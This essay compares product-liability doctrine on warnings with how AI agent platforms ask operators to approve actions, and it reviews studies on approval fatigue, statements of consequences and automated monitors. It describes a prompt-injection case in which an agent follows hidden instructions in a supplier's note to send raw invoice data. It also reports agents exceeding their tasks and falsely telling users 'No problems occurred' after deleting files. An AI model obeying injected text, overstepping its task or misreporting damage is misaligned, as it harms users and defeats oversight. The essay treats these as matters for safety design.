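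Martinez knew that mixing the two sizes was dangerous and said he would never have done it knowingly. But a 16-inch tyre had just come off that rim, so he assumed the rim was the same size. The rim's size was marked in small letters on its inner side, where dirt made them unreadable. The label gave him a general rule, but he didn't know that it applied to this wheel. The dental manager had the same problem, because knowing that merges can destroy records doesn't reveal which of four hundred merges is destroying one.

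Justice Hecht, dissenting, agreed that comment j was wrong but thought the majority had gone too far the other way. The stronger bead only reduced the risk, since anyone who kept pumping could still burst the tyre, whereas Martinez would have avoided injury altogether if he had obeyed the label and not leaned over. Thousands of tyres had carried such labels, but the record showed only one other claim involving a labelled tyre. Nearly all of the thirty-four earlier claims against Goodrich concerned tyres without the pictures. Hecht added that when careless users win damages, careful users pay higher prices.

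His figures suggest that the label helped, but they don't show by how much, because the opinions don't give the number of unlabelled tyres in use. The majority and the dissent really disagreed about how much risk remains after a warning, which a maker can try to measure. Tyre companies learned about that risk mainly from accidents and lawsuits. A software platform can count how many people cancel when they see a warning screen, and how many of those who continue later ask for their data back.

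Twerski (2025) writes in *A Quarter Century After the Products Liability Restatement* that courts in a majority of US jurisdictions now ask, for most products, whether there was a reasonable alternative design. The law firm Porter Wright (2025) describes an Ohio case in which an appeals court revived a claim about a boat's design because the trial judge had considered only the warning labels.

Some states' laws favor sellers more. Kenneth Ross, a product liability lawyer, writes in In Compliance Magazine's *Failure to Follow Warnings and Instructions* that statutes in Arizona, New Jersey, North Carolina and Indiana protect a manufacturer when the injured person ignored its warnings. In a 2023 Indiana case, a person died after cutting an empty drum with a flame, despite a label warning that even an empty drum could explode. The court held that the seller could not reasonably have expected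 this misuse, and the claim failed. A clear warning may therefore protect a company much more in Indiana than in Texas.

These cases concern physical goods, and their application to AI software is less settled. The European Union's AI Act, however, sets out a similar order. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers of high-risk AI systems must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks they can't eliminate, and supply information and sometimes training. They must also consider how much technical knowledge to expect of the organisation using the system. The rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). An office agent that tidies up dental records may not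 count as high-risk, in which case these requirements wouldn't apply to its provider.

### The case for leaving some risk in

Making a product safer can cost money and make it less useful, and people are entitled to buy dangerous things. In *Danger Is My Business* (2014), the law professor Ausness defends many of the rules that let companies sell products that are less safe than they could be.

Some products, such as whisky and hang-gliders, can't be redesigned to remove the risk without becoming different products, so courts generally require only that sellers warn about hidden dangers. An agent that clears out full disks is a little like this because it has to be able to delete files, but it doesn't need to be able to delete them immediately and permanently.

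Most courts require no warning about obvious dangers. When people broke their necks diving into shallow above-ground pools, a Michigan court rejected their claims that the maker should have warned them. Unnecessary warnings can also make people less attentive to the ones that matter. Obviousness does not defeat a claim that the product was badly designed, although a jury may take it into account. With AI agents, the serious danger is often not the obvious one. Everyone knows that merging patient records removes duplicates, but it is much less obvious that the agent may treat a father and son with the same name as one patient.

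Ausness also points out that safety features raise prices, which will lead some buyers to choose something cheaper and more dangerous. Similarly, a manager fed up with a read-only AI agent could give the database password to a less careful one. Some safety features also get in the way of the work. Tractors are safer with roll bars, but a roll bar may not fit under a low roof, and the US Army rejected seat belts in its jeeps because soldiers might need to jump out quickly.

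The US Consumer Product Safety Commission sometimes gives these considerations less weight than the courts do. Ross reports that some of its staff regard a product as defective if people predictably ignore its warnings and a safer design was possible. The commission sued a maker of infant loungers after several deaths, and the company's lawyers object that this reasoning could apply to every product on the market.

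New York has a useful rule for deciding when a maker may leave a safety feature to the buyer. Its highest court laid the rule down in 1999, in a case about a bus that reversed into a driver at a depot. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm, but the bus company turned it down because the neighbours might complain of the noise, and told its drivers to sound the horn instead. The manufacturer was not liable. As the New York Court of Appeals' *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* restates the rule, three things must be true:

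- The buyer knows the product thoroughly and knows that the safety feature is available.
- The product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature in some normal uses.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without it, given how they plan to use the product.

The New York Appellate Digest (2021) describes a similar claim, involving a truck, that survived because the employer testified he hadn't known he could buy an alarm.

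This rule fits badly with the argument from consent. The injured bus driver had chosen nothing, yet her employer's choice defeated her claim against the manufacturer. The court reasoned that the employer could judge the risk better than the manufacturer, which is an argument about knowledge rather than consent. Ausness acknowledges that buyers who decline safety equipment save money while their employees or other users bear the extra risk, and he suggests letting injured workers sue their employers in such cases.

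A platform could apply the New York test to any setting that turns a protection off. A database administrator who disables automatic backups because her company already makes its own would pass the test, but the dental manager would not, even with the same setting and the same warning.

### A decision table for AI actions

Before relying on a warning, a platform can ask whether a non-expert could recognize the risk in that case and do anything about it, whether anyone could reverse the damage, and who would bear it. The table applies these questions to three actions.

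| Question | A warning may be enough if | Deleting duplicate holiday photos | Texting every patient of a practice | Merging patients' charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a non-expert perceive the risk? | They can see what is wrong in this case | Yes, by looking at the photos | Yes, by reading the text and the list of recipients | Rarely; a bad merge can look like a good one |
| Can they do anything about it? | They can stop it in time | Yes | Yes, until it goes out | Hardly, if one approval covers every merge |
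| Is it reversible? | Someone can undo it cheaply | Yes, if the photos go to a bin first | No | Only with a backup, and only once somebody notices |
| Who bears it? | The operator | The operator | The patients | The patients |
| What should the platform do? | Warn | Use a bin and say how long it keeps the photos | Show the text and recipients, ask once, then wait a few minutes before sending | Keep all allergy notes, make a backup, and ask only about doubtful pairs |

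A single answer can show that a warning is not enough. If the operator can't perceive the risk or can't act on it, a warning will not work, however well written. If the operator can do both but the damage would be permanent, the platform should look for a way to make it reversible and, if there is none, stop and ask. If the damage would fall on someone else, the operator's agreement does not excuse the platform from taking reasonable precautions of its own.

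The decision is easy for the photographs. The bin uses some storage for a few weeks, and the only warning anyone then needs is a sentence about when the photos disappear. Without the bin, the photographer would have to check hundreds of near-identical pictures before pressing the button, which most people won't do.

The manager can easily read a single text message saying that the practice is closed on Friday. But if the agent writes a different message for each of two thousand patients, mentioning their treatment, nobody will read them all, and the first answer in the table changes from yes to no. The platform could then limit mass messages to a fixed template without medical details. The messages would be less personal, but one sent to a wrong number would no longer reveal a patient's treatment.

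Knowing who bears the risk isn't enough to decide between warning and removing the risk either. Someone who asks an AI system whether to stop taking a blood thinner before having a tooth out bears the whole risk of a wrong answer but probably can't recognise one, and a bleed or a stroke is hard to reverse. A warning that AI can make mistakes gives them little to act on. It would be safer for the system not to answer yes or no and to refer them to the dentist or the prescribing doctor, although this is slower and some people will not follow it up.

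For the chart merge, the design changes remove most of what the original screen warned about. They leave a smaller question that the manager or a receptionist is well placed to answer. For example, the agent may find two accounts for a John Murphy with the same address and birthday but different middle initials, and it can't tell whether they belong to one man or to twins with the same first name. When the platform asks, it still has to make clear what happens if the answer is wrong.

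## Writing an explanation a non-expert can act on

Even after a platform has made backup copies and kept every allergy note, only someone at the practice can answer a few questions, such as whether two accounts for John Murphy belong to one man or to twins. To answer them well, the manager needs to know what the agent will do, whom it could affect, whether anyone can undo it, and what the manager can do instead. A manager who isn't told the alternatives can only approve the action or abandon the job. Many of the prompts that agents show today leave out most of this information.

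### Prompts that show commands

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files on people's computers. Most of the reports came from users of programming agents. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. Codex asked permission to run a dense one-line script that checked for the file, edited it and searched it afterwards. The script would change one word in one file, but the prompt showed only the script. One option was to approve that editing command and never be asked about it again.

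Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is inside run. Zhong and colleagues write that approval prompts "show commands rather than their filesystem effects".

Zhong and colleagues counted uninformative prompts as a cause in only 31 of the 290 reports. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168, and weak safeguards in the software around it to 218 (a report could have several causes). In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking. So clearer wording alone would not have prevented most of this damage, although they think uninformative prompts are one reason people stop reading prompts or switch them off. People post reports like these when something has gone badly wrong, so the counts don't measure how often agents do damage. Among the reports that revealed whether the user could recover the files,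 40 per cent involved a permanent loss of some or all of them.

Even professionals may not fully understand what their agents are doing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 people who work in software and then surveyed 115. Almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding of what their agents were doing. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". In the survey, 73.0 per cent claimed full understanding, yet 62.6 per cent had doubts about what agents claimed to be doing. People tend to overrate their own understanding, so the interviews may be closer to the truth.

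Fewer than half of the respondents who answered questions about permission requests said they read them carefully, and a third said they skim. But of all 115 respondents, 73.9 per cent go through the agent's changes by hand afterwards, and 67.0 per cent look at its logs or reasoning. Programmers can check the changes this way because their tools list every changed line and let them restore an earlier version. The dental manager has no such list. A platform that copies a programmer's prompt into an office product therefore gives the manager the commands without the programmer's means of checking them, and the explanation beforehand has to compensate.

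### What to include

Around 2011, Microsoft's usable security team wrote 24 pages of guidance on security warnings, with 68 pieces of advice, and soon found that engineers had no time to read it. *Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings*, by Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack, describes how the team reduced the guidance to the acronym NEAT, which says a warning should be necessary, explained, actionable and tested. A warning is actionable if the person could realistically take steps that lead to the right decision, whether or not anything is wrong.

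Under "explained", Reeder and colleagues list eight elements:

- which program is asking, and about what
- the harm that could follow from a wrong decision
- the options
- which option the system recommends
- steps for reaching a decision
- evidence to weigh
- what will happen under each option
- what the user knows that the system doesn't

The last element is the reason for asking the manager. Software can compare two addresses, but only someone at the practice can phone Mr Murphy. If the manager has no information that the platform lacks, a prompt only passes on a decision the platform could have made itself.

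This guidance dealt with decisions such as whether to open a website or run an unfamiliar program, where the reader usually owned the computer at risk. The list doesn't separately mention harm to other people or whether anyone can reverse the result. Both matter when an agent edits other people's medical records.

Telling an operator truthfully whether a change can be reversed takes more than checking for an "Undo" button. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, the person undoing the change must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A backup at the dental practice meets the first condition, but the second fails if only the platform's support staff can restore it. The third fails once a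 patient has taken a drug that a dentist prescribed from the wrong chart, because restoring the chart doesn't undo the dose.

Restoring a saved copy can also erase newer entries, as it would have at the practice. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi simulated a colleague adding to a file an agent had edited, and restoring the saved copy erased the addition. Software that merged the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. In a database, removing a table the agent had created could also remove a row someone had since added, while leaving the database looking exactly as it had before the agent changed it. So an undo line should state who can reverse the action, until when, and what they would lose.

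Even researchers find it hard to label how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents use on a five-level scale, from harmless to irreversible. When one of them later reviewed 150 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more severe. Part of the difference came from assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery.

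In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, high stakes alone were not enough to make participants want to confirm an action. Effects that were permanent or visible to other people seemed to matter more, although the tasks differed in too many ways to separate these causes. The interface also didn't make clear when the agent would go from drafting to acting on the outside world.

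Permission may also be hard to take back. Michael and Roesner found in mid-2026 that once a user had given Claude Cowork access to a folder, the user could not withdraw it within that session. The only ways they found to withdraw it were to use the computer's operating system, where it allowed this, or to uninstall the app. They also found that the Claude chatbot, with a tool set to "Needs approval", sometimes created an email draft without asking, so the setting's name gave users a wrong explanation of what it did.

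### The dental prompt, rewritten

In the invented case, the manager saw one general warning and then nothing. Suppose the agent had instead asked about each merge in the way programming agents do:

```
UPDATE appointments SET patient_id = 20417 WHERE patient_id = 31882;
DELETE FROM patients WHERE patient_id = 31882;
Allow?   Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No
```

The first line moves appointments from one account to another. The second deletes the first account, along with any note in it. The manager would see two numbers. A database administrator would see that a record was about to disappear, but not that it held the only note of a patient's allergy. Neither could make a good decision from this screen, so the problem is more than a lack of training.

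The rewritten prompt assumes the design changes already described: the platform keeps the notes from both accounts, keeps the old account until a dentist confirms the merged chart, and asks only about doubtful pairs.

> Are these two accounts for the same person?
>
> John P. Murphy, born 4 March 1988, 12 Mill Lane. Last visit in June. Allergic to penicillin.
>
> John T. Murphy, born 4 March 1988, 12 Mill Lane. Last visit in September. No allergies on record.
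>
> If you merge them, dentists will see one chart with the notes, X-rays and medicines from both. If they are two people, such as twins, a dentist could treat one using the other's history.
>
> You can separate them again yourself until a dentist confirms the merged chart. You would have to sort anything added since the merge by hand. Separating them will not undo any treatment.
>
> If you are not sure, keep both. Each chart will show a warning about the other, including the allergy, until someone has asked Mr Murphy.
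>
> Keep both and ask him / Same person, merge / Different people, keep both

The manager can act on every line of this without knowing what a database is. It names the person who could be harmed and explains how. It mentions twins because a reader who hasn't thought of them will look at the matching birthdays and press "merge". It leaves out data loss because the platform has already dealt with that risk. It also leaves out "I understand and accept the risk", since the manager can't accept a risk on Mr Murphy's behalf.

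The line for people who aren't sure needed the most care. Keeping both accounts can be dangerous too, because if they belong to one man, a dentist who opens the second one will find no allergy. The prompt therefore has to explain what keeping both does, instead of promising that "nothing will change", and the platform has to make that choice safe by putting a warning on both charts.

The text is about 150 words long. If it takes forty seconds to read and answer, four hundred pairs would take nearly four and a half hours, so an explanation this full is practical only if the platform has reduced the number of pairs to perhaps ten.

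### Testing a statement of consequences

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares a screen built on similar principles with three others. One of its scenarios shows why a description of a single action can mislead. A user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine unless the reader knows what is in it.

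Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, six of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. Twenty people used each of four screens. The first, a conventional prompt, briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of all the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect above the buttons. For the invoices, this statement explained that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the reader still had to compare it with the instruction.

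| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

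The statement of consequences more than halved unsafe approvals relative to the conventional prompt, but it roughly doubled the time per decision. Participants also found it much more demanding, and they turned down 17 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 10 with the conventional prompt.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by a further 8.3 when Hossain and colleagues arranged the same facts around the consequence. After allowing for differences among participants and scenarios, they estimate this second fall at 7.9 points, but it is uncertain, and the 95 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true difference) runs from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. A careless participant is likely to be careless in most of their twelve decisions, so 240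 decisions by twenty people provide much less information than 240 decisions by different people would. Hossain and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance. The arrangement may well help, since participants decided faster and understood more, but the study can't rule out that it makes no difference to unsafe approvals.

Even with the best screen, participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, about one in four. When the problem depended on a chain of several intermediate steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the statement. People in ordinary offices may do worse, because half of the requests in the study were malicious, and someone who sees one bad request in a thousand has much less reason to look for it.

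Plain language doesn't guarantee good decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Every prompt described the action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the eighteen actions went beyond what the task called for. Participants who had to approve each action separately approved 40.3 per cent of these excessive actions, and 35.3 per cent of them approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

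Some of these approvals were probably reasonable. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach only because nobody had asked for it. Many travellers would welcome such a call. Approving a permanent deletion is harder to excuse, though nobody lost a real timesheet. Participants in all of Yan's groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is weak evidence that an explanation worked.

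### Who supplies the facts

The agent is a poor source for a statement of consequences, and relying on it can mislead the operator. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent of the reports that revealed how it reacted to the damage. One agent claimed "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. An agent that has mistaken twins for one man is also likely to describe the merge as harmless.

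Hossain and colleagues therefore took the facts from a separate monitor, which recorded what the agent did and tracked where each file's contents came from. In a test on 120 actions that broke a user's instructions, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and could not assess six. In the dental practice, a monitor that failed to find the allergy note would produce a clear prompt that didn't mention penicillin. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking every claim to its evidence and marking gaps explicitly, but they haven't tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

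They also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, this cut runs with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. These figures aren't directly comparable with the results for the screens, but they are a reason to use a prompt only for what the software can't settle.

The agent can also work first and then show the person the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the user reviews actual changes instead of a forecast. The agents could inspect the effects too, and in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage they noticed and reversed the damage themselves. For the Murphy accounts, the platform could show the manager the merged chart before it replaces anything.

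### Caution and judgement

An explanation can make people warier without making them any better at deciding. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this with 500 American adults and AI systems that answer health questions. One group saw only the usual disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. Four other groups read a series of cards about specific risks, each with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The groups' cards differed in whether they dealt with AI in general or health in particular, and in whether they explained how the technology produces such errors. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations.

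The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from an average of 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations (d = -0.45), which is a small to medium effect. The health-specific cards lowered trust further, while explaining how the errors arise made no clear difference. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

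The effects depended on what people already knew. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, the people who scored lowest on a two-question quiz about AI trusted it most and were most certain about when to rely on it. The cards lowered trust most among low scorers. Only high scorers were more confident after reading the cards than similar people who saw the disclaimer. People who don't much enjoy analytical thinking were less confident.

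A loss of confidence isn't necessarily bad, because people who know little about AI may be too sure of when to trust it. Zhou and colleagues measured confidence with a single question and did not test whether people's decisions were right. They also took most of the cards' text from lists of risks written for researchers, and clearer wording might have worked better.

The written comments suggest that participants needed more practical advice. One concluded that "we can and should verify all important information before acting", but few mentioned what they would check or how. Researchers on health warnings have long distinguished between conveying a threat and giving people a way to respond to it. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers that found that frightening messages work better when they include advice on what to do.

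The approval study can distinguish better judgement from added caution. People who have only become more cautious will refuse more requests of every kind, whereas people who judge better will refuse more of the unsafe ones and still approve most of the legitimate ones. Participants approved legitimate requests about 37 points more often than unsafe ones with the conventional prompt, and about 62 points more often with the statement of consequences. So the statement mostly improved judgement, though it also made participants a little more cautious.

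People who can't check a medical answer can still judge whether to bring a question to an AI system at all, and where to take it instead. When someone asks whether to stop a blood thinner before having a tooth out, a useful reply would be something like this:

> Do not stop or skip your blood thinner because of anything you read here. The right answer depends on your dose, why you take it and what the dentist plans to do, and a mistake could cause heavy bleeding or a stroke. Phone the dental practice before your appointment and tell them the name of the medicine. They can check with the doctor who prescribed it. Keep taking it as prescribed until the dentist or that doctor tells you otherwise.

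The reader can follow this explanation without knowing how a language model works. It refers the medical question to someone who can judge it, rather than teaching the reader to do so.

Pairing each risk with a response also seems to work in longer documents. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave 235 people either a full report on a proposed AI system or a one-page card listing each risk beside what the developer would do about it. Participants then wrote an email for or against the system. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails, whether they were AI developers, compliance experts or members of the public. Writing an email is a more deliberate task than answering a prompt, so the result may not carry over fully, but it suggests that a longer explanation doesn't necessarily inform people better.

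Plain writing is also harder than it looks. Bogucka and colleagues kept their phrases to about ten words and avoided technical terms, yet an early version of the card was still written at a level for sixteen- or seventeen-year-olds. The T in Microsoft's NEAT stands for "tested", and the Murphy prompt would be easy to test. The platform could show it to a dozen receptionists, along with other pairs of accounts whose owners it has already confirmed, and count how many pairs they merge correctly. If they merge none, the wording has made them cautious but hasn't helped them decide.

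## Deciding when and how often to ask

A dozen receptionists who try the Murphy prompt once in a quiet room will probably read it, but the practice needs someone to read it on a busy afternoon, with a patient waiting, after several similar prompts. People pay less attention to a signal the more often they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. Approval fatigue is habituation to AI agents' requests for approval. A platform therefore has to decide when and how often to interrupt the operator, as well as how to word the question.

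### How attention fades

According to the usual theory, a person who sees a warning forms a mental model of it and unconsciously compares later warnings with that model. If a new warning seems to match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018).

In the first experiment, fifteen people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day, five days running, while a device tracked their eyes. Each day they saw forty security warnings four times each, mixed with ordinary screenshots, and rated how serious the warnings were. Activity in brain areas that process images fell as the warnings recurred. The average number of points participants' eyes rested on also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the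 decline. Half of the warnings varied in appearance, with a red background, a symbol or a small movement, and attention to these fell more slowly.

People in a scanner don't have to choose between heeding a warning and finishing a task, so the second experiment measured behaviour. Students downloaded, tried and ranked three phone apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them not to install any app that asked to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on this rule and could lose course credit for breaking it too often. They saw about five permission warnings a day, and roughly a third of these listed a forbidden permission.

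At the start, students turned down 87 per cent of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55 per cent among those whose warnings always looked the same and 76 per cent among those whose warnings kept changing. The students had understood the rule and had a reason to follow it, so a test of understanding on the first day would not have predicted the result. They saw five warnings a day, far fewer than many agents produce.

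Habituation may not be the whole explanation. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm and might reasonably have decided that the warnings meant little. But this was true of both groups, so it doesn't explain why the changing warnings remained more effective.

Changing a warning's appearance slows the decline without stopping it, and nobody in this experiment used the changing version for longer than three weeks. It also doesn't help a reader who doesn't understand the warning. An earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues cite may be more useful for the Murphy prompt. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its text, and only 14 per cent noticed at once. A receptionist who has just answered nine prompts about matching patients could miss the one line in the tenth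 that mentions penicillin. The platform should make the line that differs the most prominent thing on the screen, and keep the standard wording small.

### Why people heeded some browser warnings

Around 2010, many security researchers believed, mainly from laboratory studies, that people ignored nearly all computer warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested this belief against more than 25 million warnings that real users of Chrome and Firefox saw in May, June and early July 2013. The browsers recorded whether each person went back or clicked through to the site.

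Most people heeded warnings about sites that spread malicious software or steal passwords. In the standard versions of Chrome and Firefox, they clicked through 7 to 23 per cent of these warnings, depending on the browser and the danger. Chrome users clicked through 70.2 per cent of warnings that the browser could not confirm a site's identity, while Firefox users clicked through 33 per cent of the equivalent warnings. Such a warning may mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has just set up its certificate wrongly.

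Several things could explain that gap. Firefox remembered a person's decision about a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit, so Chrome users probably saw more warnings that they already knew to be false. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, so the warnings its users could skip were for less important ones. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could account for at most 15 of the 37 percentage points.

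They also found signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of identity error 82 per cent of the time, and half of those clicks came within about 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a rarer error, the figures were 57 per cent and 2.7 seconds. The errors may have occurred on different kinds of sites, so frequency is not the only possible cause.

Extra clicks did little to make people reconsider. To get past Firefox's identity warning, people had to press "I Understand The Risks" and then two more buttons, and 84 per cent of those who pressed the second also pressed the third. People bypassed Chrome's malware warning, which took two clicks, more often than Firefox's, which took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when the warning appears, and that further buttons rarely change their decision. Adding a tick box to an acknowledgement dialog with an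 "Accept" button is therefore unlikely to make operators reconsider.

These figures are old, and both browsers have since changed. A few years later, Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. Users had many reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning, which depended on the situation, and the researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, behind bad decisions.

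Neither browser study contradicts the app store experiment, because what people learn from warnings depends on how often the warnings are right. The malware warnings relied on a list of dangerous sites that was almost never wrong, most people rarely saw them, and a person who turned back usually lost only a web page. An agent's permission prompts appear many times a day, nearly always concern something harmless, and delay a job the operator has asked for. The browser studies show that people will heed a rare and reliable warning, but they are a poor guide to how people treat frequent permission requests.

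### What approval rates can and can't show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that nobody reads the prompts, though many people treat it as proof. If 999 requests in 1,000 are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of all requests, and someone who never looks approves 100 per cent. A rate of 97 per cent is lower than either. To tell whether people review requests carefully or approve them by reflex, a researcher needs to know how they respond to requests they should refuse.

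Users' responses to plans are slightly more informative. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users rejected 39 per cent of these plans, so they do read some of what the agent shows them. But people mostly reject a plan because they want the work done differently, and they may not be looking for danger.

By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all permission checks switched off. Zhong and colleagues think people accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A platform that asks too often may therefore lead operators to switch off its prompts altogether.

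Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research firm had recruited for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped it. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

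This experiment is much more informative than the approval rate, because every approval of the planted command was a mistake. (A platform could plant similar requests to test an individual operator.) But Anthropic has an interest in the result. It published the figures in the post that announced automated review as the default, and a customer who doesn't have to watch an agent can leave it working for longer. The post gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were to spot.

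The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a deleted file would not have been their own, so some may have approved requests that they would have stopped at home. Others may have been more careful than usual because they knew that someone was evaluating them. The setting is less likely to explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, because it stayed the same throughout. But the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been hastier than the rest.

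People did much better in two experiments described earlier. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, they refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, and more when the prompt stated the consequences. In Yan's study, they refused about 60 per cent of the excessive actions. Bad requests were common in both studies, whereas Anthropic's testers met only one planted command in a session. The studies differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with people looking less carefully when danger is rare. Danger is probably even rarer with real agents.

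Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged and that came from customers who had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each. It rated 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval, and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review, as having serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because customers chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

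### A hundred prompts a day

The effect of a low detection rate is clearer over several months. Suppose an operator answers 100 prompts a day for 100 days, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure). The operator then answers 10,000 prompts, ten of which are dangerous.

If the operator does as well as Anthropic's testers, they will stop 13.6 per cent of the ten dangerous commands, or about 1.4 on average, and approve the rest. Nearly one such operator in four would stop none. The 1.4 may be too high, because half of each day's prompts come after the fiftieth, and the testers stopped only about one dangerous command in twenty after that point.

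Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues spent sixteen seconds on the conventional prompt. At that rate, the operator would spend about 45 hours answering prompts. At two seconds a prompt, the operator would spend five and a half hours but would read hardly anything.

The automated check would stop about nine of the ten if it performed as well as it did on the planted commands. It missed 17 per cent of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, so eight may be more realistic. In the earlier tests, Anthropic also found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, which would be about forty here over the hundred days. The agent would often then find another way to do the job.

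Having the same tired person review the commands that the automated check allows would add almost no protection. The testers had stopped six of the 116 planted commands that the check allowed.

By the end of the hundred days, the operator has approved eight or nine dangerous actions. The platform was in a better position to foresee that most of the dangerous requests would get through, because it could do this calculation before it shipped the product and the operator couldn't. Yet the platform has a record of every click, and those clicks look like evidence that the operator foresaw the harm and accepted it.

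### Asking, setting rules or leaving it to a model

A platform can ask the operator to approve each action, let the operator set rules in advance, or have a model review the actions. Yan's study tested each approach with a different group. All three groups faced the same eighteen actions, seven of which were overreach.

In the first design, people decided on every action. In the second, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the person, which included all seven cases of overreach. In the third, people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

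| Design | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the person was asked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 59.6% | 40.3% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions | 53.9% | 46.1% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 66.8% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Standing rules protected people least, even though people set them calmly and in advance. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking every time (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second design, but that difference was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either, because people had to set them first.

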